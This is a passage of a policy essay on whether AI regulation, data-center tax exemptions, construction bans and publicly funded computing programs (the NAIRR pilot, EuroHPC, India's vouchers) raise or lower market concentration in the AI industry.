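Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier. If a law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Developers that fell behind would drop out of its scope as the leaders moved ahead, which is what a legislator worried about concentration should want. The law would still miss a capable model that needed little compute.

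Maldonado prefers a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That would fix the problem of efficient models, but a small developer might have to pay for expensive tests to learn whether the law applied to it. Europe can adjust its threshold more easily than California can, because the European Commission can amend it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

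### The disputed cost of the AI Act

For most small European firms, the important part of the AI Act is its rules on high-risk uses, and estimates of what those rules cost vary widely. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it assumed that an average high-risk system costs €170,000 to supply. It estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost.

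Those figures leave out the quality management system, the documented procedures for design, testing and record-keeping that providers of high-risk systems must have. A study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) for the Commission estimated that a firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that later published Maldonado's article, concluded in 2021 that a small firm could pay up to €400,000, roughly the top of that range plus a year's maintenance. That amount is 40 percent of a year's profit for a firm with €10 million in sales and a 10 percent profit margin.

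The Center also estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, based on an extra cost of 17 percent on AI spending in general. CEPS researchers objected that the 17 percent was meant for firms that weren't already doing anything the Act requires, and that the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk. Adjusting only for the high-risk share lowers the estimate to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion.

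CEPS makes the stronger case about the total cost, but the effect on concentration depends more on which companies already have a quality management system. Established makers of medical devices have one because other laws require it, while new companies usually don't. The €400,000 estimate is too high for a typical firm but may be about right for an entrant, which makes the high-risk rules a better example of a barrier to entry than anything in the American laws. The Act reduces the burden by letting small firms scale these procedures to their size. None of the estimates covers the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

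The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since July 27, 2026, also delayed the costs of complying with the high-risk duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment left the duties for developers of general-purpose models in place.

Delaying the Act's high-risk duties helps start-ups with a product nearly ready, because they can win customers before they have to pay for compliance. But the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterward. A longer delay lets incumbents sell more products under that exemption, and a firm that enters in 2028 will have to compete against them while paying the full cost of compliance. The exemption is worth less to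 suppliers that redesign their products often, as AI suppliers do. The delay therefore probably helps entrants a little until the deadline and incumbents a little after it.

The Act reserved concessions, such as simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines, for firms with fewer than 250 employees. The Commission's Omnibus proposal also extended several of these to firms with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in revenue. In the United States, the burden of compliance is heaviest for firms with around 500 employees. If the same is true in Europe, this extension does more for competition than the delay, because it reduces the burden on companies large enough to take customers from a market leader.

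## State tax exemptions for data centers

Most American states exempt data centers from sales tax on servers. Legislators offered these exemptions to attract investment and jobs, often to poor or rural areas, and were not particularly trying to spread AI capability. The exemptions therefore show how a regional subsidy can affect an industry led by a few firms. Nearly all of them require a minimum investment, so companies too small to meet it pay a tax that their larger competitors avoid.

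*Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, Walczak's paper for the National Taxpayers Union, credits Virginia with popularizing sales tax exemptions for data center equipment. Northern Virginia had been a center of the internet since its early days, but by the late 2000s the state was losing data center projects to North Carolina and other states. It introduced its exemption in 2010. Today 38 states exempt data center equipment or have no general sales tax.

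### Who qualifies in Virginia

According to the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state agency that runs the program, an operator must normally invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. Where unemployment and poverty are above the state average, $70 million and 10 jobs are enough. The operator generally has three years to reach these targets and buys its equipment tax-free in the meantime. If it falls short, it must repay all the tax it saved, with interest.

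In fiscal 2025, 56 operators reported buying $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software and saving $1.94 billion in tax, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). That is about 5.9 percent of the price, so an operator that buys $20 million of servers without qualifying for the exemption pays about $1.2 million in tax that a qualifying competitor would not.

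The repayment rule adds a risk that is greater for small firms. An operator that runs out of money after buying $120 million of equipment would owe the state about $7 million plus interest because it fell short of the required $150 million. A hyperscaler can be almost certain of reaching that amount.

Because data centers spend so much on equipment, even a 5.9 percent saving matters. Walczak cites a think tank, the Tax Foundation, which modeled a data center with $1 billion of capital investment, $220 million in yearly revenue and $33 million in yearly profit. At average American rates, it would pay $58.3 million in sales tax in the first year and about $9.7 million in each later year. Over ten years, that is 6.6 percent of revenue. An operator without an exemption would have to charge about 7 percent more than an exempt one to earn the same profit.

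However, few firms in Virginia bear this cost. About 90 percent of the industry uses the exemption, according to the state's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC, *Data Centers in Virginia*, 2024). Since 2012, tenants of a shared data center have been able to qualify together with its owner. A start-up with $20 million of servers can put them in a shared building whose owner has an agreement with the state, sign up as a participant, and pay no sales tax on them. The exemption mainly excludes firms that run servers in their own small buildings or own a shared data center too small to qualify.

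The lower thresholds for distressed areas have not solved those areas' main problems. JLARC notes many of them lack the power supply and large, flat sites that data centers need, or are far from customers. The industry's economic benefits remain concentrated in Northern Virginia. JLARC thinks distressed areas could compete for AI training, which doesn't have to be near customers.

### The extensions to 2040 and 2050

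Virginia's ordinary exemption ends in June 2035. In 2023 the legislature offered longer terms, in a package originally designed for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. An operator can keep the exemption until 2040 if it invests $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs, or until 2050 if it invests $100 billion and creates 2,500 jobs.

These amounts are large even for this industry. All the companies in the program together invested about $118 billion in the four fiscal years through 2025, and a single operator must invest 85 percent of that total to qualify for the longest extension.

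The extensions can affect competition long before 2035, because companies usually compare costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a site, according to JLARC. Suppose two companies, one with the longest extension and one with none, each install $100 million of equipment in 2027 and replace it every five years at the same price. Neither pays sales tax in 2027 or 2032. The company without an extension pays about $5.9 million in each of 2037, 2042 and 2047, or $17.6 million in all, while the other pays nothing.

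Virginia's $150 million investment threshold excludes small operators, but a well-funded challenger can meet it with a single building. The $35 billion threshold for extensions excludes most challengers too, so the extensions are the part of the program most likely to increase concentration. They have not done so yet, and the legislature has until 2035 to offer all operators the same terms.

Nobody outside the state government can check how much of the current benefit goes to the largest firms, because state law forbids officials to publish figures that could identify a company. The published total is consistent with all 56 recipients having equal shares, which would give an HHI of 179, and with one company receiving 65 percent, which would give an HHI above 4,200.

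### Who benefits in Texas and Washington State

Texas has a stricter rule on shared buildings. To qualify under the Texas Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*, a site must have at least 100,000 square feet, $200 million of investment over five years, 20 new jobs and a single occupant, which may not sublet any of the space. A start-up that puts $20 million of servers in a shared data center therefore owes $1.25 million in state sales tax, plus local tax. A 2015 bill in the Texas Legislature would have extended the exemption to shared data centers that invested at least $100 million, but the current rules exclude them.

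Texas exempts data center projects with at least $500 million of investment, 40 jobs and 250,000 square feet from both local sales tax and the state's 6.25 percent sales tax for 20 years. Smaller qualifying sites are exempt from only the state tax, for at least 10 years.

A rich newcomer can still qualify by renting a whole building. Subtxt Press' *Texas Data Centers*, one journalist's compilation of the state's public registry, lists CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, as the occupant of a site owned by another firm. Microsoft occupied 14 of the 112 sites registered in early 2026, and cryptocurrency miners ran 22. The exemption therefore reaches well beyond the three hyperscalers, but site counts are weak evidence of who gains most, because one large AI data center may save more tax than a dozen small ones.

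The cost of Texas's exemption has grown far faster than legislators expected. The Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026) put it at $14.6 million for 2014 and 2015 together and a projected $3.3 billion for 2028 and 2029. The state also knows little about whether companies keep their promises. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by July 2026 the state had audited 20 of 138 approved data centers and found six in breach, at least four of them for creating too few jobs.

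Washington State publishes what each recipient saves, so it is the best place to see who benefits. ProPublica and The Seattle Times examined the records in 2024 and found that the exemption had saved companies more than $474 million since 2018, with more than 65 percent of that going to Microsoft. Legislators approved the exemption in 2010 to create jobs in rural areas. Microsoft told the reporters it employed 417 people in its data centers in the state. It saved nearly $68.4 million in 2023, or about $164,000 per data center employee in the state.

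Microsoft's large share doesn't show that the exemption raised concentration, because the saving is proportional to purchases. Showing that would require finding competitors that bought servers in the state without qualifying, or that decided not to buy there because they couldn't qualify. Microsoft is also based in Washington, so its share there is a poor guide to its share elsewhere.

In 2022 the legislature extended the exemption to the Seattle area, which already had many data centers, and the results give clearer evidence that money went to companies already in place. The *2026 tax preference review* (2026) by Washington's legislative auditor found that four owners' certificates and six tenants' certificates had produced savings of $42.4 million. The holders used them only to refurbish existing buildings, not to build new data centers. The auditor recommended letting the program expire.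 The amounts are small and tenants shared in them, so the exemption enriched existing companies more than it measurably increased concentration.

Most states disclose less than Washington does. Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against costly business incentives, found that 14 states don't disclose how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks, and that Georgia, Virginia and Texas each lose at least $1 billion a year (States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026)). Another of the group's reports found that at least 36 states offer data center incentives but only 11 name the companies that receive them, according to Forward Kentucky's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds*. The 11 include Texas and Washington but not Virginia.

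### The exemption and the threshold

Defenders of the exemptions object to calling them subsidies. *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (Michel 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a generally available exemption for business inputs moves the tax code toward neutrality. Walczak makes the same case in more detail. A sales tax is supposed to fall on what consumers buy. If a state taxes a cloud company's servers and then taxes the goods a store sells using that cloud, the customer pays tax twice, once directly and once through a higher price. This is why 46 states exempt factory machinery automatically or have no sales tax. Texas's exemption for manufacturers is worth $11.5 billion a year, several times as much as its exemption for data centers, but attracts no comparable opposition.

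Taxing servers could even help the largest firms. The Reason Foundation's *Texas' data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* (2026) points out that a tax on sales between businesses encourages companies to do more work in-house, which puts smaller firms at a disadvantage. Suppose one operator buys finished servers for $20 million and a hyperscaler assembles equivalent ones from $14 million of components. At Virginia's rate, the operator pays about $1.2 million in tax, while the hyperscaler pays about $800,000 if the state taxes only the components.

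These arguments support an exemption, but not a minimum investment requirement. Nearly every state exempts manufacturers' machinery no matter how much they buy, but only New York and West Virginia exempt all data centers in the same way. Walczak also considers the conditions a mistake, and thinks they appealed to officials because they could point to particular projects that their policy had brought in. Whatever the motive, a minimum investment limits who can receive the subsidy, which in Stigler's theory makes it attractive to incumbents.

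The exemptions favor large firms because of the threshold, which ranges from $2 million in parts of Maryland to $450 million in Kentucky (Hong, 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*). For small firms, how a state treats shared buildings matters at least as much, and this also varies by state.

| State | Main conditions | Shared data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $150 million and 50 jobs; less in distressed areas | Owner and tenants qualify together |
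| Texas | $200 million and 20 jobs | Excluded |
| Illinois | $250 million and 20 jobs | Owner's and tenants' investments count together |
| Florida | $150 million and 100 megawatts of power for servers | Allowed if each tenant has at least 1 megawatt |
| Michigan | $250 million and 30 jobs for a company's own data center | Exempt without a minimum investment |
| New York | None | Exempt without a minimum investment |

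Michigan's rules are nearly the reverse of Texas's. A shared data center in Michigan is exempt if at least 75 percent of its revenue comes from unaffiliated businesses, while a company that builds for its own use has to invest $250 million to qualify. Florida, by contrast, raised its power requirement from 15 to 100 megawatts in August 2025, so a mid-sized data center that would once have qualified no longer does.

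Removing Virginia's threshold might not cost very much. If the tenth of the industry that doesn't use the exemption buys equipment in proportion to its size, exempting it would cost the state and its localities a little over $200 million a year, on top of the $1.94 billion they already forgo. This rough estimate leaves out servers in offices and other buildings that the state doesn't regard as data centers.

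Hyperscalers may also pass some of their tax savings on to small firms through lower cloud computing prices, though how much depends on subsidy incidence, or how a subsidy's benefit is split between sellers and buyers.

### What the 90 percent estimate means

In 2019 JLARC estimated that companies using Virginia's exemption would not have made 90 percent of their data center investment in the state without it. The Virginia Department of Taxation expects the data centers built in fiscal 2024 and 2025 to produce $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over the five years after each year's investment, or $2.1 billion after subtracting the cost of the exemption. Based on JLARC's estimate, it assumes that without the exemption companies would still have made a tenth of the investment and paid full sales tax on it, producing $858 million. By this calculation the exemption leaves Virginia and its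 localities nearly $1.3 billion better off.

The 90 percent figure may be too high. Data center companies told JLARC that the exemption matters when they choose a site, but they have an interest in saying so. Greg LeRoy, who runs Good Jobs First, told ProPublica that cheap hydropower would have drawn data centers to central Washington anyway. California taxes servers in full and still has 11.7 percent of the data centers in the seven leading states.

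Other evidence suggests that taxes do influence where companies build data centers. California has only 3.7 percent of those states' planned data centers. Microsoft moved cloud servers out of Washington in 2009, citing local tax laws. When Washington's exemption briefly lapsed in 2011 and 2012, several companies built or expanded in Oregon, which has no sales tax.

Even if the 90 percent figure is right, it only describes where companies built, and most of Virginia's competitors offer similar exemptions. If Amazon builds a $10 billion data center in Virginia instead of Ohio, Virginia gains computing power that Ohio would have had, but Amazon's share of American computing power stays the same. Critics therefore can't use the figure to argue that 90 percent of the hyperscalers' capacity in Virginia exists because of a subsidy.

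The exemptions could still raise national concentration in two ways. If many states have thresholds, small operators face higher costs than large ones almost wherever they build. The exemptions also make data centers cheaper, and hyperscalers may be better able than others to build more in response. No published study appears to have measured either effect. The first effect is probably small so far, since most of Virginia's industry qualifies and even a start-up can rent space in an exempt building there. It would grow if more states copied Texas's exclusion of shared data centers, or if Virginia let the ordinary exemption lapse in 2035 while the extensions continued.

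### Repeals and pauses in 2026

Voters turned against data centers in 2026, mainly because of electricity prices, water use and the cost of the tax breaks. States responded by cutting exemptions, which could raise the cost of new projects by 7 percent or more, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins 2026). How a repeal affects competition depends largely on whether it covers data centers that already have an exemption.

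Ohio and Arizona restricted new exemptions but spared data centers that already had them. In May 2026, Ohio's governor told the state's tax authority to stop considering new applications. A bill to end new exemptions by law had its first hearing in November but is unlikely to pass, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026). Priest (2026) reported in *Data centers dominated 2026 session* that Arizona's budget froze its exemption for new data centers through 2029.

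Under a pause of this kind, an operator that already has an exemption can keep replacing its servers tax-free, while a newcomer pays full tax on its first ones. In the Tax Foundation's example, the newcomer would owe $58.3 million in its first year. The advantage grows when chips improve faster, because operators then use the exemption more often, for example by replacing servers every three years instead of every five. But hyperscalers also want to build new sites in Ohio and Arizona, and they pay the same tax on those as anyone else.

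Washington State, by contrast, ended its exemption for replacing or refurbishing old servers on July 1, 2026, but kept one for new data centers (Plautz, 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). This helps entrants because it raises taxes only on firms that have already built data centers. The benefit may not last, because Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the exemption for new data centers too (Robinson, 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). If the legislature agrees, every operator will pay the same rate from then on, although the older ones will still have the servers they bought tax-free.

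States have a good reason to let existing data centers keep their exemptions. Many operators built under long-term agreements, and Walczak warns that breaking these would frighten investors in other industries. But the more fully a state honors old agreements while refusing new ones, the more it favors companies that arrived early. Texas senators plan a bill to reform or repeal the state's exemption, and the legislature will have to choose between frightening investors and favoring those companies.

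Virginia kept its exemption for data centers but added a tax on their electricity. The state Senate had proposed ending the exemption in January 2027, and the dispute delayed the whole budget. The resulting compromise taxes data centers 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028 and caps total collections at $600 million a year (Wingfield (2026), *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $9.6 million. Old and new sites pay the same rate, so the tax doesn't reward companies for having built early. If anything, it slightly favors newcomers, since newer chips do more computing per kilowatt-hour.

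The electricity tax, however, leaves the investment threshold in place. An operator too small for the exemption may have to pay both the new tax and the taxes that larger operators avoid. A federal proposal by Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio would address the threshold more directly. It would tax data centers on the full value of any state or local incentive they receive (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026), which would cancel the benefit of qualifying.

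### Bans on new data centers

Some legislators want to stop construction. In April 2026, Maine's legislature sent the governor a bill for the first statewide ban, which would block new data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. At least 14 states besides Virginia considered ending or limiting data center development in 2026, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group.

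A ban hurts new entrants more than a tax does. A newcomer can raise money to pay a tax, but it can't build under a ban. Meanwhile, existing data centers keep running, and their owners can install better chips. Whether a ban increases concentration still depends on who would have built the data centers it blocks.

Suppose three companies in a region have data centers of 500, 300 and 200 megawatts, so the HHI of capacity is 3,800. A ban on new capacity would keep it there. If the leader and a newcomer were each going to add 200 megawatts, the HHI would have fallen to about 3,370 without the ban, so the ban leaves concentration higher than it would have been. If the leader was going to add all 400 megawatts, the HHI would have risen to about 4,800, so the ban leaves concentration lower.

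Hong cites a forecast that hyperscalers will remain a main source of data center growth, which makes the second case a real possibility. Maine's ban would also exempt data centers below 20 megawatts, so a small operator could still build there. A ban in one state changes little nationally, because companies can build in another. If many states adopted bans, existing data centers would become more valuable, and a newcomer that needed a large one would have to rent from a company that already owned one.

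## Publicly funded computing for researchers and small firms

Public computing programs are for people who can't afford to build a data center: university researchers, students and, in some countries, small firms. Governments let them use state-owned supercomputers or pay for their time on commercial ones. The best-known American program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), whose stated purpose was to democratize AI research. Unlike the privacy law or the tax exemptions for companies that build data centers, it was mainly meant to spread capability.

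### The proposal and the objection

The idea dates from late 2019, when Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford University called on the government to give researchers computing power, government data and expert help. According to Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), 22 universities and a bipartisan group of legislators supported the proposal, and on January 1, 2021, Congress authorized a task force to plan the program. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, co-led the task force with the White House science office. The members NSF lists include Li and Andrew Moore, who then managed the AI business of Google Cloud, a likely supplier to the program.

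In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and another research group, Data & Society, asked the task force to reconsider the plan. They argued that only the large technology companies could supply the infrastructure any time soon, so the government would have to license it from them. A program meant to counter the companies' power would then "expand and entrench" it (AI Now Institute, *Democratize AI?*, 2021). Meredith Whittaker, a cofounder of AI Now, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. She pointed out that even the CIA rents its AI infrastructure from Amazon instead of building its own. The two groups wanted NSF to pay for scholarships and neglected fields of research, and to stop letting companies share the cost of its AI institutes.

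Google and IBM backed the program and rejected the criticism. In FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*, Moore said that none of the large AI companies thought one company should supply all of academia. If the program used several clouds, no company would have a monopoly.

That reply deals with monopoly but not with the critics' main point, which was about a handful of companies together. If a program spends all its money on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, their combined share of the cloud market rises, however evenly it splits the money among them. Their share, now 61 percent, falls only if they receive less than 61 percent of the spending.

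### Where the pilot's computing came from

NSF started a two-year pilot in January 2024. The government offered time on supercomputers it already funded, and companies donated credits and equipment time. The critics had expected the government to license computing from the cloud companies.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, estimated the government's contribution as of April 2024. Six systems at national laboratories and university computing centers had a combined capacity equal to about 5,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Other sciences already used most of that capacity, and AI projects received about 3.3 million hours, measured in chip-hours on some machines and server-hours on others. If one project had received nearly all of this time and used it with perfect efficiency, it could have performed 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold at which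 the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. That was probably enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, but not GPT-4.

Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, provided 87.5 percent of the government's part of the capacity, and the government planned to retire it in October 2024.

The companies' contributions varied a great deal in size and in the conditions attached, as NSF's list of partners shows.

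| Donor | Computing or model access | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $24 million on its DGX Cloud service | General |
| Microsoft | $20 million of Azure cloud credits | General, with an emphasis on trustworthy AI |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | General |
| Voltage Park | 1 million chip-hours | General |
| Cerebras | Systems with up to 4 exaFLOPS (4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) | General |
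| EleutherAI | 100,000 chip-hours | Training a model for scientific research |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million of access to its models | Safety and social effects; teaching and research at minority-serving colleges |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Climate change |

The donations were probably worth more AI computing time than the government's first allocation, which was equal to about 1.2 million hours on an H100 by CSET's figures. Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged $44 million, which would buy 4.4 million hours even at $10 per chip-hour, four times the rental price assumed earlier for a training run. The comparison is rough, because researchers can also spend credits on storage or access to models, and the government has since allocated more time. But Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company that joined later, gave a million H100 hours, according to NSF.

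The critics were wrong about which way the money would flow, at least in the pilot, but right that the program would rely on large companies. That reliance lets donors influence what researchers study. Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) that the offers often came with conditions, since the companies had defined which researchers or topics they would support. In the table, mainly the model developers set such conditions, while the largest gifts of computing are fairly open.

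The donors also include Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, which make AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. Each offered researchers access to its systems. The stated capacity of Cerebras's offer exceeds that of the six government systems combined, though the two figures may be based on different ways of counting operations.

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. NSF counts more than 800 research projects. If 800 projects shared the $44 million from Nvidia and Microsoft equally, each would receive $55,000, enough to rent a server with eight H100s for nearly four months at $2.50 per chip-hour. That can be enough to make a doctoral thesis possible, but it is far below the cost of training a frontier model.

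### Who keeps a subsidy for computing

Whittaker describes the program as a subsidy to technology companies. When a government pays for somebody's computing, the seller's share of the benefit depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices. Economists call the split between buyer and seller the incidence of the subsidy.

Suppose many sellers compete to rent out chips at a price p per hour, and the government gives buyers a subsidy of s for each hour. Demand grows, and the sellers' price rises by some amount x. Buyers then pay s − x less than before. How far the price rises depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, e_D, is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply, e_S, is the percentage by which sellers increase their output when the price rises by 1 percent. Since purchases must equal sales,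 both have to grow by the same percentage:

e_D × (s − x)/p = e_S × x/p

Solving for x/s, the sellers' share of the subsidy, gives

sellers' share = e_D/(e_D + e_S)

If the price elasticity of demand is 1 and that of supply is 0.25, sellers keep 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the subsidy. On a chip-hour that costs $2.50, a 50-cent subsidy raises the price sellers receive to $2.90. Buyers pay $2.40 and use only 4 percent more computing.

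These values are illustrative. The low figure for supply represents a period when chips are scarce and nobody can add capacity quickly. If sellers have a few years to build factories and data centers, e_S could be much higher. If e_S is 4, sellers keep only 20 percent. The formula also assumes competition, and a supplier with market power may raise its price by more or less than the formula predicts.

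Public computing would backfire most clearly if the government's spending on researchers' chips raised the price for everyone. A start-up outside the program would pay the higher price without receiving any help, so it could afford fewer chips.

But the price rises noticeably only if the program is large compared with the market. When a program adds d percent to total demand, the price must rise by about d/(e_D + e_S) percent to bring purchases and sales back into balance. Marketplace put the pilot's budget at $140 million. If the government had spent all of it on H100s at $30,000 each, it would have bought about 4,700. CSET cites estimates that Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000 of these chips by 2024, and Google and Amazon 50,000 each. The 4,700 chips equal about 1.2 percent of those 400,000, so with the same elasticities the price would have risen by about 0.9 percent.

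The true effect must have been far smaller, because the government's machines already existed, the companies donated time on their own machines, and those four companies were not the only buyers of chips. The task force's full plan would have cost $2.6 billion. If that money were spent entirely on chips, evenly over six years, it would buy about 14,400 a year and raise the price by about 3 percent in a market of the same size. The market has grown a great deal since, so the same plan would raise the price less today.

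The pilot therefore can't have raised concentration by making chips more expensive. If it strengthened the largest companies, it did so through revenue or through the skills and habits its users acquired.

### Revenue, training and habit

The pilot brought its donors little revenue, since they were giving computing away. The full program might have brought them more. Myers West expected it to consist largely of licensing contracts with cloud companies, which would send money to Amazon, Microsoft and Google and, through them, to Nvidia. The effect of such contracts on concentration would depend on how much of the money went to competitors.

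A stronger concern is that the pilot gets researchers used to its suppliers' products. Nvidia's contribution includes workshops, boot camps and hackathons for the pilot's users, and software licenses for national supercomputing centers. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, points out that Nvidia's chips require its own software, CUDA. A student who learns to program in CUDA gains skills that are less useful on a competitor's chip. A researcher who has built a project around Azure may stay there when the credits run out because moving it would cost too much. According to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, one University of Michigan team used Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Azure and OpenAI through the pilot. It therefore relied on a leading company at each of three layers of the industry.

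The researchers' own later spending is too small to affect concentration much. If all 900 teams went on to spend $100,000 a year with their donors, that would be $90 million, in a cloud market worth hundreds of billions. Any larger effect would have to come from students who later choose suppliers for their employers. By an earlier NSF count, the pilot had supported 6,000 students.

The pilot's effect on these students depends on what they would have learned without it. Most would probably have learned Nvidia's CUDA anyway, rather than how to program AMD's chips, because Nvidia had nearly the whole market for data-center graphics processors when the pilot began. Summit itself ran on Nvidia's processors. Some of the pilot's users did get a rare chance to try a Cerebras or Groq system. The worry is more plausible for cloud services, because a researcher without credits might have used a university's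 own machines and never become familiar with Azure.

Nobody appears to have tracked which suppliers the recipients chose afterward, so the habit argument remains a reasonable but untested suspicion. NSF could test it by comparing applicants who narrowly won an allocation with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners were much more likely to be paying customers of their donor two years later, the pilot would have created a habit.

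Defenders of the pilot argue that a researcher with donated access is better off than one with none. They are right. The critics' alternatives, scholarships and audits, may be good uses of public money, but they don't give a computer scientist at a small college any computing power. Donated access can also help outsiders check the donors. For example, OpenAI's credits support research on AI safety, though OpenAI gives up little control when it chooses which critics to support.

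However, this defense concerns researchers' welfare, and all 900 teams can benefit while their donors gain market share at other suppliers' expense. Davies and Vipra accept that public computing can support research but see a risk that it will entrench monopolies unless governments also act to shape the market. They recommend protecting such programs from industry lobbying, using procurement as part of a wider industrial strategy, and considering conditions on the users. NAIRR could take a modest step in this direction by requiring its teaching materials and tools to run on more than one supplier's systems. This would weaken researchers' habit of relying on the donors' systems while keeping the donations.

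### NAIRR's budget in 2026

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is making the program permanent (GovExec, 2026). In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award pays for a national portal, user support, training and coordination. It doesn't pay for new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if the whole award went to chips, $7 million a year would buy only about 230 at $30,000 each.

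Some public money for machines comes from elsewhere in NSF's budget. In August 2026 the agency announced $100 million for regional computing hubs, initially ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The Texas center is also building a large national computing facility that will serve NAIRR's users. NSF requested $81 million to continue its construction in the *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

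For fiscal 2026, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $25 million for the pilot and its Senate counterpart proposed $30 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) and its summary of the Senate bill. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration proposed cuts to NSF, which Congress doesn't have to accept. It requested $655 million for all of the agency's work on AI, down from $965 million two years earlier. Its request for the whole agency was $4.0 billion, $4.8 billion less than Congress had provided for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

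If the government spends too little on its own machines, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) will probably depend more on its donors, and large technology companies could end up supplying most of the computing that researchers use. This is now a likelier risk than the one critics feared in 2021, that generous public spending would flow to those companies. Nvidia already contributes as much as the government to some projects. It is providing $77 million for a separate effort to build open AI models for science, and the National Science Foundation is providing $75 million.

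### Publicly owned machines and vouchers

Europe relies much more on publicly owned machines. Its main program, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 (Nagar and Eaves, 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*). Researchers, public bodies and companies can apply for free time on its network of supercomputers, which includes LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. In late 2024 the European Union added the AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with support for start-ups and industry. It planned to have 15 factories by 2026 and to buy nine new supercomputers, tripling EuroHPC's capacity for AI.

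This arrangement avoids one of NAIRR's problems. A start-up that trains its model on Leonardo instead of Azure takes business away from a hyperscaler and doesn't build its product around tools that only one cloud company sells. If the AI Factories have any effect on concentration among cloud providers, they should therefore reduce it slightly.

Publicly funded supercomputers don't do much to reduce concentration at the chip layer. LUMI uses AMD's graphics processors, which shows that a public buyer can choose a challenger, but Leonardo uses Nvidia's. When the European Union buys a machine with Nvidia chips, Nvidia gains a sale just as it would if Microsoft were the buyer. A large public buyer could use its orders to support competing chip designers, but if it just wants the fastest machine this year, it will usually strengthen the leader.

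Public ownership also doesn't guarantee that small firms get computing time. The original EuroHPC rules required companies to publish their results, which suits a university better than a start-up whose main asset is a method its competitors don't have. The AI Factories are more clearly for business, but Nagar and Eaves give no figure for the share of time that small firms receive. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the program spreads capability among companies or mainly supports research.

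The effect of public computing on concentration depends on who gets time on the machines. In China, Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-run institute in Shenzhen, used its supercomputers to train some of the Pangu models of Huawei, one of the country's largest technology companies. Huawei and the laboratory are also leading the construction of a national computing grid. Nagar and Eaves cite this as an example of AI research on public machines, but it also shows an incumbent using them. If a large firm receives public computing time that its smaller competitors can't get, the machine increases concentration among developers even though the state owns it.

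India uses a third method. Its national AI program gives users vouchers to spend with commercial suppliers and is setting up an online marketplace where researchers, students and entrepreneurs can find computing. Davies and Vipra classify this as "market-based provision". They think it can support small AI companies but risks simply subsidizing incumbents.

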